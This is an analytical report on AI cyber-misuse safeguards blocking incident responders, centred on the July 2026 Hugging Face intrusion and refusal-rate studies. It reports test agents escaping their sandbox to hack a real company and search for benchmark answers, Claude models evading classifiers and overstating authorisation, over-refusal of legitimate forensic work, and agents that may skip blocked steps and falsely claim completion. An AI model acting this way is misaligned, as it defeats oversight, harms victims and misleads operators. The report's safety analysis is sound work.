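# When AI misuse safeguards obstruct cyber defenders, and what export controls on intrusion software teach

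## Why can a safeguard against hacking stop the people investigating a hack?

An AI model that can find a flaw in software and write code to exploit it would help a criminal, so companies that sell access to AI models train them to decline such work and run filters that block it. These safeguards can also block incident responders, the people who detect, investigate, contain and repair break-ins to computer systems, because a responder who asks a model for help often has to show it what the intruder left behind, including attack code and stolen passwords. In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into such refusals while looking into a break-in.

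Governments ran into a similar problem when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement extended their export controls to hacking tools in 2013. The Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among some forty states on which arms and dual-use goods need an export licence. Security researchers protested that the wording covered their own tools, and the members later added exemptions. In this report, "dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, while export law uses the term more narrowly to mean useful for both civilian and military ends.

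### An ordinary break-in

Suppose a freight company runs a public server that shows customers where their parcels are. The server's mapping software has a flaw that its makers announced two weeks ago, but nobody at the company has installed the fix. One evening, the company's monitoring software flags a strange file on a different machine, the one that holds the customer database.

The responder on duty starts with the logs, the records that servers keep of requests and connections. Most lines come from customers, but a few hundred contain commands that list the server's user accounts, print its network settings and probe the machines around it. She pastes these into an AI model and asks what each command does and in what order the intruder ran them. This is forensic work, the part of incident response that reconstructs what an attacker did from logs, code and other traces.

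One long, odd request comes just before the first command. It is the exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. This one makes the mapping software run a stranger's text as if it were part of the program. The company has three more map servers, and the surest way to learn whether they are vulnerable too is to run the exploit against a copy of one on an isolated machine.

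The exploit fetched a second file, the payload, which is the code an attacker runs once an exploit has worked. Its author scrambled it so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The responder needs it unscrambled to find out whether it copies files, destroys them or installs a hidden way back in.

Every ten minutes the payload contacts an address in a rented data centre. This is command and control, the channel an attacker uses to direct compromised machines. Attackers commonly disguise this traffic as normal traffic, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods. So the responder has to work out the format of the messages before she can search the network for other machines sending them. Last, she finds a text file of employees' usernames and passwords. She has to learn which logins still work, lock those accounts, and check whether the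 intruder has already used them.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, making them the most common way in for the sixth year running. The invented case closely resembles a real one. After a break-in at a large federal agency in 2024, analysts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recognised the attackers' scanning from web logs and traced their entry to a flaw in a mapping server. The analysts also found scripts for remote access, a tool that relayed command-and-control traffic, and evidence of password guessing. The attackers had been inside for three weeks. They had found the flaw with Burp Suite, a scanner that professional security testers also use, and relied on other publicly available tools for much of the rest of the attack.

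Attackers and responders handle the same material. The intruder ran the exploit on someone else's machine to steal from it, while the responder runs it on a copy her employer owns in order to close the hole. They differ in their purpose, their authority and what they do with the result, but the exploit's code shows none of these. The same problem can arise when no attack is in progress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be a step towards a repair or towards an attack.

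Some of the responder's requests are riskier to answer than others, though. Explaining log entries would be of little use to a criminal. Helping to get a captured exploit running would be of more use to him, but the responder needs that help to test the other three servers.

### How a provider stops a request

A refusal is a decision by a model or its provider not to answer a request. Providers have several ways to refuse requests, and they often use more than one at a time.

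One kind of safeguard is training the model itself to decline harmful requests, sometimes with an explanation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that monitors requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful, either before the answer begins or partway through. Some of its false positives, the legitimate requests it blocks, are deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described how it sets the classifiers on its Claude models to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier release. When a responder's request falls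 within the margin, the block is not necessarily a malfunction, because Anthropic foresaw such cases and accepted them so that it could release the model widely.

On two other Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This matters to investigators who share logs with the model, because an intruder may have written the suspicious lines, as in the freight company's logs. Anthropic's pricing rules suggest that such blocks are not rarely mistaken. According to *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity is not one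 of them.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, a provider can send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In the Claude apps, a flagged cybersecurity request to Opus 5 goes by default to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice, and the conversation then stays on the older model. The user can switch back, but Anthropic warns that the same safeguard may trip again while the original request is still in the conversation. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude get no fallback unless they configure one. A fallback is more useful to the responder than a refusal, but it gives her a weaker model for what may be the hardest part of the job.

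The bluntest safeguards apply to whole accounts. Providers look for patterns of misuse after the fact, and Anthropic may then warn a user, ban the account or put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Those totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many security workers lost access by mistake. Even one mistaken suspension disrupts much of a response team's work because it blocks harmless requests too.

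Users may not know which of these mechanisms acted. OpenAI tells its security customers to expect both messages from a system that blocks, slows or reroutes requests and refusals from the model itself. When a classifier refuses a request to Claude, the software that called the model receives a code marking the refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber", though the category can be blank. Anthropic's guidance is inconsistent about refusals by the model itself. Its documentation lists them as ordinary text, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says they carry the same code as a classifier's block.

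The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A clearer explanation might get a model that declined on its own to help, but it may do nothing about a classifier triggered by the attached log, and a banned user has to appeal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends that users whose requests are held back ask a narrower question, leaving out exploit details the defensive goal does not require. That is sensible advice for someone asking how to configure a firewall, but the freight company's responder can't follow it very far because she is examining the exploit itself.

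### What a restriction can be tied to

Whoever writes a restriction on hacking help, whether a company or a government, has to attach it to something. There are four main candidates.

A capability-based restriction applies to a tool or model because of what it can do, regardless of who uses it or why. Whoever writes the restriction must describe in technical terms what separates dangerous items from ordinary ones. The restriction errs by also restricting every defender who needs the same function.

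A restriction on an activity depends on what the user asks for. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone use Opus 5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities but diverts requests to generate exploits. The provider has to identify the task from the request, and it makes mistakes when attackers and defenders need the same task done or when an attacker splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that split its requests this way. After the model refused its direct requests for malicious code, the group asked for building blocks, some of which OpenAI judged "not inherently malicious" unless someone used them that way.

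A restriction can also depend on the user. Under verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. The provider needs trustworthy evidence of both, and it can mistakenly reject honest people who lack the paperwork or admit a bad actor who has it. Checking also takes time. Professionals can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* if the company's classifiers interrupt their malware analysis or exploit testing, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. A responder who first applies on the day of a break-in may get an answer after the intruder has finished.

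The last candidate is the stated purpose, but a liar can type the same sentence as a responder. Models can still give it a lot of weight. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, then erase the activity logs. Only the introductory words differed, yet three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. Claims of authority have the same weakness. OpenAI expects its security customers to work only on systems they own, operate or have permission to test, but a prompt alone cannot prove that they do.

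### How export controls work

Export law has had to choose among the same four options for much longer. An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending an item abroad. It is not a ban, as *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) points out. Governments publish control lists that describe items mostly by capability, using technical characteristics such as the precision of a machine tool. If a product matches an entry, whether it needs a licence usually depends on the destination. The officials who decide on an application can also consider the buyer and the intended use.

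The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates these lists among its members to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. It is not legally binding, and each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and enforces them itself. The same entry can therefore burden companies more in one country than in another.

Requiring an individual licence for every shipment would stop much harmless trade. Governments therefore write licence exceptions, which let an exporter send a controlled item without an individual licence under stated conditions. One US exception lets an engineer take a controlled laptop to most countries as a tool of the trade, provided that it stays under the engineer's control and is brought back within a year.

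Export control lists cover knowledge as well as goods, because a manufacturer barred from shipping a machine could otherwise email the drawings for the buyer to build it. Export law calls this knowledge "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A person can export it by sending a file or explaining a method over the telephone. Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, on the reasoning that the person could leave with the knowledge. These rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

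In most industries the compliance department handles this, but in security it affects daily work, because researchers and responders in different countries send each other new attack code in order to stop it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar rules in 2015, it said that potentially any exploit sent abroad, or shared with a foreign national, would need a licence, as Hinck recounts. If that rule had taken effect, the freight company's responder might have needed the government's permission to show the captured exploit to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk. In June 2026, a US export order also restricted access to AI models by nationality, requiring Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, access to two of its models.

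The dispute over the Wassenaar rules is relevant to AI refusals because both the rules and the refusals try to restrict an offensive capability that defenders also use. Wassenaar's members had to define hacking tools in a way that covered spyware sellers but not the people who analyse spyware, and AI companies now have to make much the same distinction between requests. An export control is public law and applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner, whereas a refusal is a private company's decision, which software makes in seconds and which can affect any user. In 2015, researchers could read the proposed text, find the clause that covered their work and argue for a different one. When a classifier blocks a responder, they usually have only a category name and a short notice on which to base an objection.

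## What happened when Hugging Face's investigators were refused in July 2026?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems through the software that processes the datasets people upload to its site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent had carried out the whole attack. An agent is a model that runs commands and acts on the results without waiting for a person. The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

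According to the same announcement, when the investigators gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team had to finish the analysis with a model on its own machines.

### The intrusion

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model receives software with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI had reduced their trained refusals and left out the classifiers that guard its public products.

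The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet and searched for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 10 July an agent gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. The next day, agents used two flaws in the dataset software to read secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. By 12 July, they had administrator-level control in several parts of its network. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, did a smaller part.

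In its first announcement, Hugging Face wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model, meaning one tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it on their own machines. Hugging Face complained, correctly, that its investigators ran into restrictions while its attacker worked without any. But the attacker had none only because a provider had lifted them for a test. The case is therefore poor evidence that criminals can easily get round the safeguards that stop defenders.

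### The blocked requests

Hugging Face recovered an unusually full record of what the agents did. Its interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which led nowhere. *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post that Onyx Digital Intelligence drafted with Claude, classifies more than 13,000 of the actions as reconnaissance or payload staging and only 56, or about one in 300, as data theft.

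The investigators wanted a timeline of the attack and a list of the credentials the agents had touched. They also needed to separate real damage from decoys and extract technical traces that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere. They first sent this work to several of the most capable commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and remnants of command-and-control traffic.

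Hugging Face said it was refused because these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". That is the customer's account, and the provider might describe the same block differently. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have a safety margin, so a block from them would not prove that the system had classified Hugging Face as an attacker.

The first announcement did not name the models. Hugging Face published a longer technical account on 27 July, and three outlets that wrote about the incident after that named Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both made by Anthropic. Onyx attributes the names to Hugging Face's own report. The security newsletter tl;dr sec names the same two and notes that there was no mention of OpenAI models refusing. But Hugging Face had originally written of "providers", plural, so another company's models may have blocked requests too. *The Guardrail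 Is Now Part of the Attack*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, reports that the models refused "a large part of the forensic work", which suggests that they did some of it.

These accounts omit much of what a provider would need to know to fix the problem. They give no version numbers for the two models, and the announcement of 16 July reproduces neither the prompts nor the refusals. Readers can't tell whether the investigators explained who they were, whether a narrower question would have been answered, or whether the refusals came from the models themselves or from a classifier. If the Fable model was Claude Fable 5, its unusually large safety margin could account for some of the blocks.

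### The switch to GLM 5.2

The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware, where no provider's classifier could block the work. Hugging Face said that AI agents working through the full log did in hours what would usually take days. It appears to be comparing this with doing the work without AI, so the result shows that GLM 5.2 was good enough for this investigation, but not how it compares with the models that refused.

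Decoding the intruders' traffic shows why responders need help with material that sets off safeguards. The intruding agents exchanged messages and stolen data through public websites. To disguise the traffic, according to tl;dr sec, they first cut the data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines each byte with a key and that anyone with the key can reverse. A program that searches the raw log for strings resembling passwords will miss everything hidden this way. Tech Trenches reports that the investigators used GLM 5.2 to replicate the attackers' decoding scheme and recovered roughly four times more leaked secrets than their first automated scan had.

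Each of those extra secrets may have been a working key that nobody had yet revoked. But a request to rebuild an attacker's decoder from captured traffic looks much like a request to build part of an attacker's toolkit, and someone who had stolen another group's tools might want the same help.

### What the refusals cost

Hugging Face's announcement gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals, but its dates imply that it was less than about three days. The company detected the intrusion in the week that began on Monday 13 July and was describing the results of the analysis by Thursday. The blocked requests, the switch and the successful run all happened within that period.

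Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 with the log analysis, and EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places that analysis after the security team had contained the intrusion. Containment and analysis may have overlapped somewhat, since OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had begun both by the time the companies made contact. But the last logged action came on 13 July, so the refusals probably gave the agents little or no extra time inside the network. Some press coverage made the stakes sound higher. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited GLM 5.2 with containing the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai), and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) presented the model as a way to fight an attack in progress.

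A different failure did delay the response while the agents were active. According to Onyx, Hugging Face's AI monitoring connected the warning signs but did not raise the severity of the alert or wake the on-call staff. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Slow forensic work can be harmful even after an intruder has gone, because stolen credentials stay usable until someone revokes them. Hugging Face limited this risk partly by acting before it had fully reconstructed the attack. It rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to a post by Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security-training institute SANS, on the institute's site. The agents had scattered benchmark code across the servers, and the responders could not tell it from real rootkits, the programs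 intruders use to hide their presence, so replacing whole machines was safer than judging each file. The team still needed the logs to learn which passwords the intruder had read and whose data it had copied.

A company with no fallback model would have lost more. By Hugging Face's estimate, its analysts would have spent days on work that took the agents hours, without a full list of the credentials to cancel during that time.

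### What people concluded from the case

"This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," Hugging Face wrote. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. The advice suits its business, since it distributes open-weight models, including GLM 5.2. Four days after the announcement, its site carried a practical guide to doing this, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). But people with no such stake gave the same advice. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, put it this way: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face's team reviewed that post-mortem, so it is not a fully independent check on the company's account.

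Keeping the work in house had other advantages. The logs referred to live credentials, and using an outside provider would have exposed those logs to another company during a break-in. A separate SANS post on the incident adds that a local model can be cheaper for processing large amounts of data, and that it frees analysts from providers' rate limits as well as their content restrictions. On this view, a well-prepared team would have used a local model from the start, and the refusals only pushed Hugging Face to do what it should have done anyway.

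That argument goes only so far, because Hugging Face tried the commercial models first and was evidently willing to send them attack data. It switched to a local model because the commercial ones refused, and it described the local model's privacy as a "second benefit". Privacy is a good reason for other companies to plan differently, but it does not make the refusals harmless, because a responder may reasonably decide that using a stronger outside model is worth exposing the data.

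Tech Trenches' more serious objection to the advice is that few victims could follow it. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, so it owns the specialised processors that large models need and employs engineers who routinely set up such models. Even a company that could afford the hardware would still have to connect the model to its logs, alerts and identity systems, and make it usable by whoever is on call. Tech Trenches guesses that the organisations able to do this are largely the ones that providers would admit to their verified-access programmes anyway. If that is right, the organisations that refusals harm most would get the least help from a local model.

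Others saw the incident as evidence against closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts closed models that failed the defenders with an open one "not hobbled by excessive guardrails". Willison, a technology blogger, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software.

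The incident is weak evidence for conclusions that broad. It shows that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked legitimate forensic work for the victim of a real attack. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody has published how many requests the team sent or what share failed. Estimating that requires measured refusal rates. The logs were also unusual. An attacker that performs thousands of actions a day leaves a record too long to read by hand, and these agents had come from an exploit-writing test and left pieces of it throughout the logs. A responder with a few hundred lines of logs from an ordinary intrusion might have had an easier time, or might have been blocked at the first exploit.

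The incident also does not justify weakening safeguards across the board. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that the guardrail problem appeared on both sides of the incident, in opposite directions. OpenAI's later tests support this. When OpenAI reran its evaluation with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in public, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The protections missing from the original test would probably have done a great deal to prevent the break-in that Hugging Face then struggled to investigate.

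Criminals can also take advantage of the permissiveness that made GLM 5.2 useful to the investigators. Tech Trenches notes that safeguards barely interfered when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking skills. For a few days in July, Anthropic's safeguards kept a victim from using a better-known model, though they could not stop an attacker from using GLM 5.2. Those safeguards may still be worth having if the models they restrict are more dangerous than anything an attacker can download, but this incident doesn't show whether they are.

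### What the providers did afterwards

Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned. It did not say in its announcement whether it had applied for verified access. It was evidently not in OpenAI's programme during the incident, because OpenAI reported on 21 July that it had now brought the company in. OpenAI also urged other defenders to apply. Applying to Anthropic during the incident might not have helped, because Anthropic's target for answering was seven business days. A request sent on Monday 13 July could have gone unanswered until Wednesday 22 July, six days after Hugging Face published its findings.

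OpenAI admitted Hugging Face's team to its programme, which gave the team better tools for strengthening its defences, but by then the team had found another way to do the forensic work. The changes OpenAI listed on 26 August deal with its own laboratory: stricter isolation of test machines, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, and training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. None concerns outside responders whose requests a safeguard blocks, which is unsurprising because nobody has named an OpenAI model among those that refused.

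Anthropic, whose models were named, also looked for escapes from its own tests. Onyx reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations. Two of the three victims had not noticed, according to Tech Trenches. The review covered whether models stayed contained during tests, not how Claude's safeguards treat people who investigate a break-in.

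## How often do AI models refuse legitimate defensive work, and what sets it off?

The most detailed measurement of such refusals is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The paper examines 2,390 requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the competition is a sanctioned exercise, the researchers treated every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate defender.

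### Refusals at a student competition

The study covered three models from 2024, which together refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. It is not entirely clear what the total includes. According to the paper, it covers vague answers that avoided the question as well as outright refusals, but Campbell (2026) describes it as outright refusals only in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study.

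Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a machine's settings so that fewer attacks work. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response, but none for log analysis. Campbell and colleagues attribute the pattern to the language of each task, since analysing malware requires talking about attacks. That explanation fits malware analysis better than hardening, which mostly involves closing off ways into a machine.

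These figures depend on how the researchers recognised refusals. They searched each answer for set phrases, including "I can't help", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". This search would have counted an answer as a refusal even if it fully explained a captured script but called it potentially malicious. To check the method, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the search flagged 50%, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the answers. So 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, and the search missed five answers that were.

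The published rates may not be upper bounds, as the researchers concluded they were. The search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers must have included far more flagged ones than a simple random sample would. If the same error rates held across all 2,390 answers, roughly 100 false alarms would offset roughly 100 missed refusals, and the true overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain, because false alarms probably cluster where a helpful answer would naturally contain the listed phrases, above all in malware analysis.

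The researchers also sorted requests into tasks by keyword. They assigned each request to the first task whose keywords it matched, and log analysis was last on the list. A request to search the logs for signs of a breach went under incident response, because "breach" was one of that task's keywords. The log-analysis group therefore contained only requests that didn't mention malware, exploits, breaches, passwords or firewalls. Its zero refusal rate is a poor guide to how often models refuse when a responder pastes in a log full of an intruder's commands.

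The study also does not show how much the refusals hindered the teams. It describes a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score but reports no result.

### Attack words and claims of authorisation

To find out what triggered the refusals, Campbell and colleagues first searched the requests for eleven words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload", "shell", "bypass" and "C2" (command and control). The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained such a word and 11.2% of the rest.

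The second group is every request without an attack word, rather than the first group's requests in milder words, although the researchers call the two groups "semantically equivalent". A student who types "payload" may be asking the model to write one, so the ratio mixes the effect of the word with the effect of the task. The percentages also imply that about 120 requests contained an attack word and that the models refused fewer than 40 of them. The other 250 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, followed requests with none of the eleven words.

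More surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of requests that contained a phrase such as "authorized" or "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side), against 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers had a model remove these phrases while keeping the technical content, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people who try to trick them often claim to be security researchers.

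This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 135 requests contained an authorisation phrase, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to about eleven refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and an authorisation phrase, is based on about ten requests. The phrases included "competition" and "defender", and "defender" would also match a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Both the paper and Campbell's post describe the rewritten requests as ones that the models had already refused. Models answer with some randomness, so a few of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try unchanged. Sending the originals again would have measured this, but the paper reports no such test.

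The paper gives one example of a rewritten request. A student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds, to train a competition team. The model refused, then gave an outline once the wording changed. This is an attack tool whatever the student's intent, and a provider could reasonably hesitate to help build it. Some of the 291 refusals may therefore have been less clearly wrong than the researchers assume.

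Evidence from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, suggests the opposite about authorisation. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, this version of Claude, which has looser safeguards for vetted users, accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, according to its *System Card* (2026). The results from the 2024 models are therefore not a good reason for responders to hide who they are. Campbell also reports that even those models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but not if the request included attack words or an authorisation phrase.

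### Meaning or vocabulary?

Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. One that used only the presence of attack words or authorisation phrases scored 0.572, and one that used only the task category scored 0.569.

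Refused requests also tended to be similar in meaning. Of the ten requests nearest in meaning to a refused one, an average of 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered one. The researchers infer that the models had learned to avoid a whole region of meaning near harmful content, which includes ordinary defensive questions. This undercuts the explanation in Campbell's own post, which attributes refusals to "surface-level lexical cues", because replacing "payload" with a milder word would often leave a request in the same region.

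Part of the gap between 0.827 and 0.572 arises because attack words appeared in only about 5% of requests, and a feature absent from the other 95% cannot predict much, however strong its effect where it does occur. The analysis shows that refusals were more closely related to the subject of a request than to a short list of words. But the higher score does not show whether the models overreacted to the subject or correctly judged some requests to be riskier, because a program that recognised requests for attack tools would predict refusals well in either case.

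Safeguards also block requests that contain no obvious attack vocabulary. Helton (2026) described one such block in April 2026, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, runs automatically at set moments. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a violation of its usage policy. The error message gave Helton the option to apply for verified access or switch to an older model, and approval for verified access took a few days.

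### What newer models refuse

The students' requests mainly tested what the models had learned in training. Anthropic noted when it launched Fable 5 that even Opus 4.6, a much later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no classifier that blocked hacking requests. Since then, trained refusals of defensive work appear to have become rare in Claude models, and classifiers now do much of the blocking.

Anthropic tests the trained behaviour with the classifiers off, running each request to Claude Code ten times. It uses 61 malicious requests and 61 that it considers sensitive but permitted, such as running network-scanning tools or analysing the results of a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses).

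| Model | Permitted requests not completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.3% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 1.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.1% | 90.7% |

These models failed on at most about 3% of the permitted requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% in the Scale AI study. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different requests and 61 is a small sample. The improvement has also been uneven. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

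Defenders fare worse when the classifiers are on. To measure the classifiers' effect, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI grader pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the model, blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the extra blocking to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

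That test leaves out many of the hardest cases, because a grader looking for purely defensive sessions will tend to discard work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as running a captured exploit against a copy of one's own server. Anthropic also defines a false positive as a block that it did not intend. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation on purpose, so blocking a professional who needs either for legitimate work does not count as a false positive.

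Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing it produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes or part of the safety margin. But these figures don't measure how often the safeguards block requests by mistake, and Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

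There is less evidence on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the newer model may be too cautious with legitimate work. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, but across all subjects, not security in particular. A high refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show whether a model also refuses more legitimate work, because the model could be better at telling requests apart or could be refusing more of everything.

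### When an agent is refused

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent assigned to contain a break-in may instead skip the blocked step, report that the job is finished and leave the machine exposed. This is a prediction, because their data come from single questions and answers.

Benchmark scores for security agents can hide refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and on BOTS v1, which poses questions about a recorded intrusion. The researchers ended a run as soon as their software detected a refusal, then scored whatever the agent had produced. On Cybench a refusal counts as a failure, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent refused a task or was unable to do it. The researchers therefore report refusals separately. Their software looks for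 an apology or policy phrase in a turn where the agent uses no tool, or for a notice that the provider filtered the content. It would miss an agent that kept working but left out a sensitive step without saying so.

One comparison gives a rough idea of how much safeguards lower an agent's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the vendor Waxell, highlights the figures as a rare measure of this loss. The benchmark covers far more than security, so the loss on security tasks alone could be much larger than five points.

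Agents sometimes try to get past a block instead of stopping. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases, agents launched helpers with permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

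### Why a share of all sessions is a poor guide for security teams

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. We can learn almost nothing from this average about how often security teams are interrupted, because they make up a small part of the user base. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve security work. If the classifier interrupted every one of them and no others, the overall rate would be only 2%.

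Biology shows that a figure of under 5% for all users is compatible with a near-total block for one group of them. In a small test in June 2026, a pseudonymous writer, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

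Rob T. Lee of SANS reported something similar. He told the security magazine CSO in June that Fable 5 automatically passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to a weaker model. This is one expert's experience, but it concerns exactly the kind of work where problems don't show up in the average.

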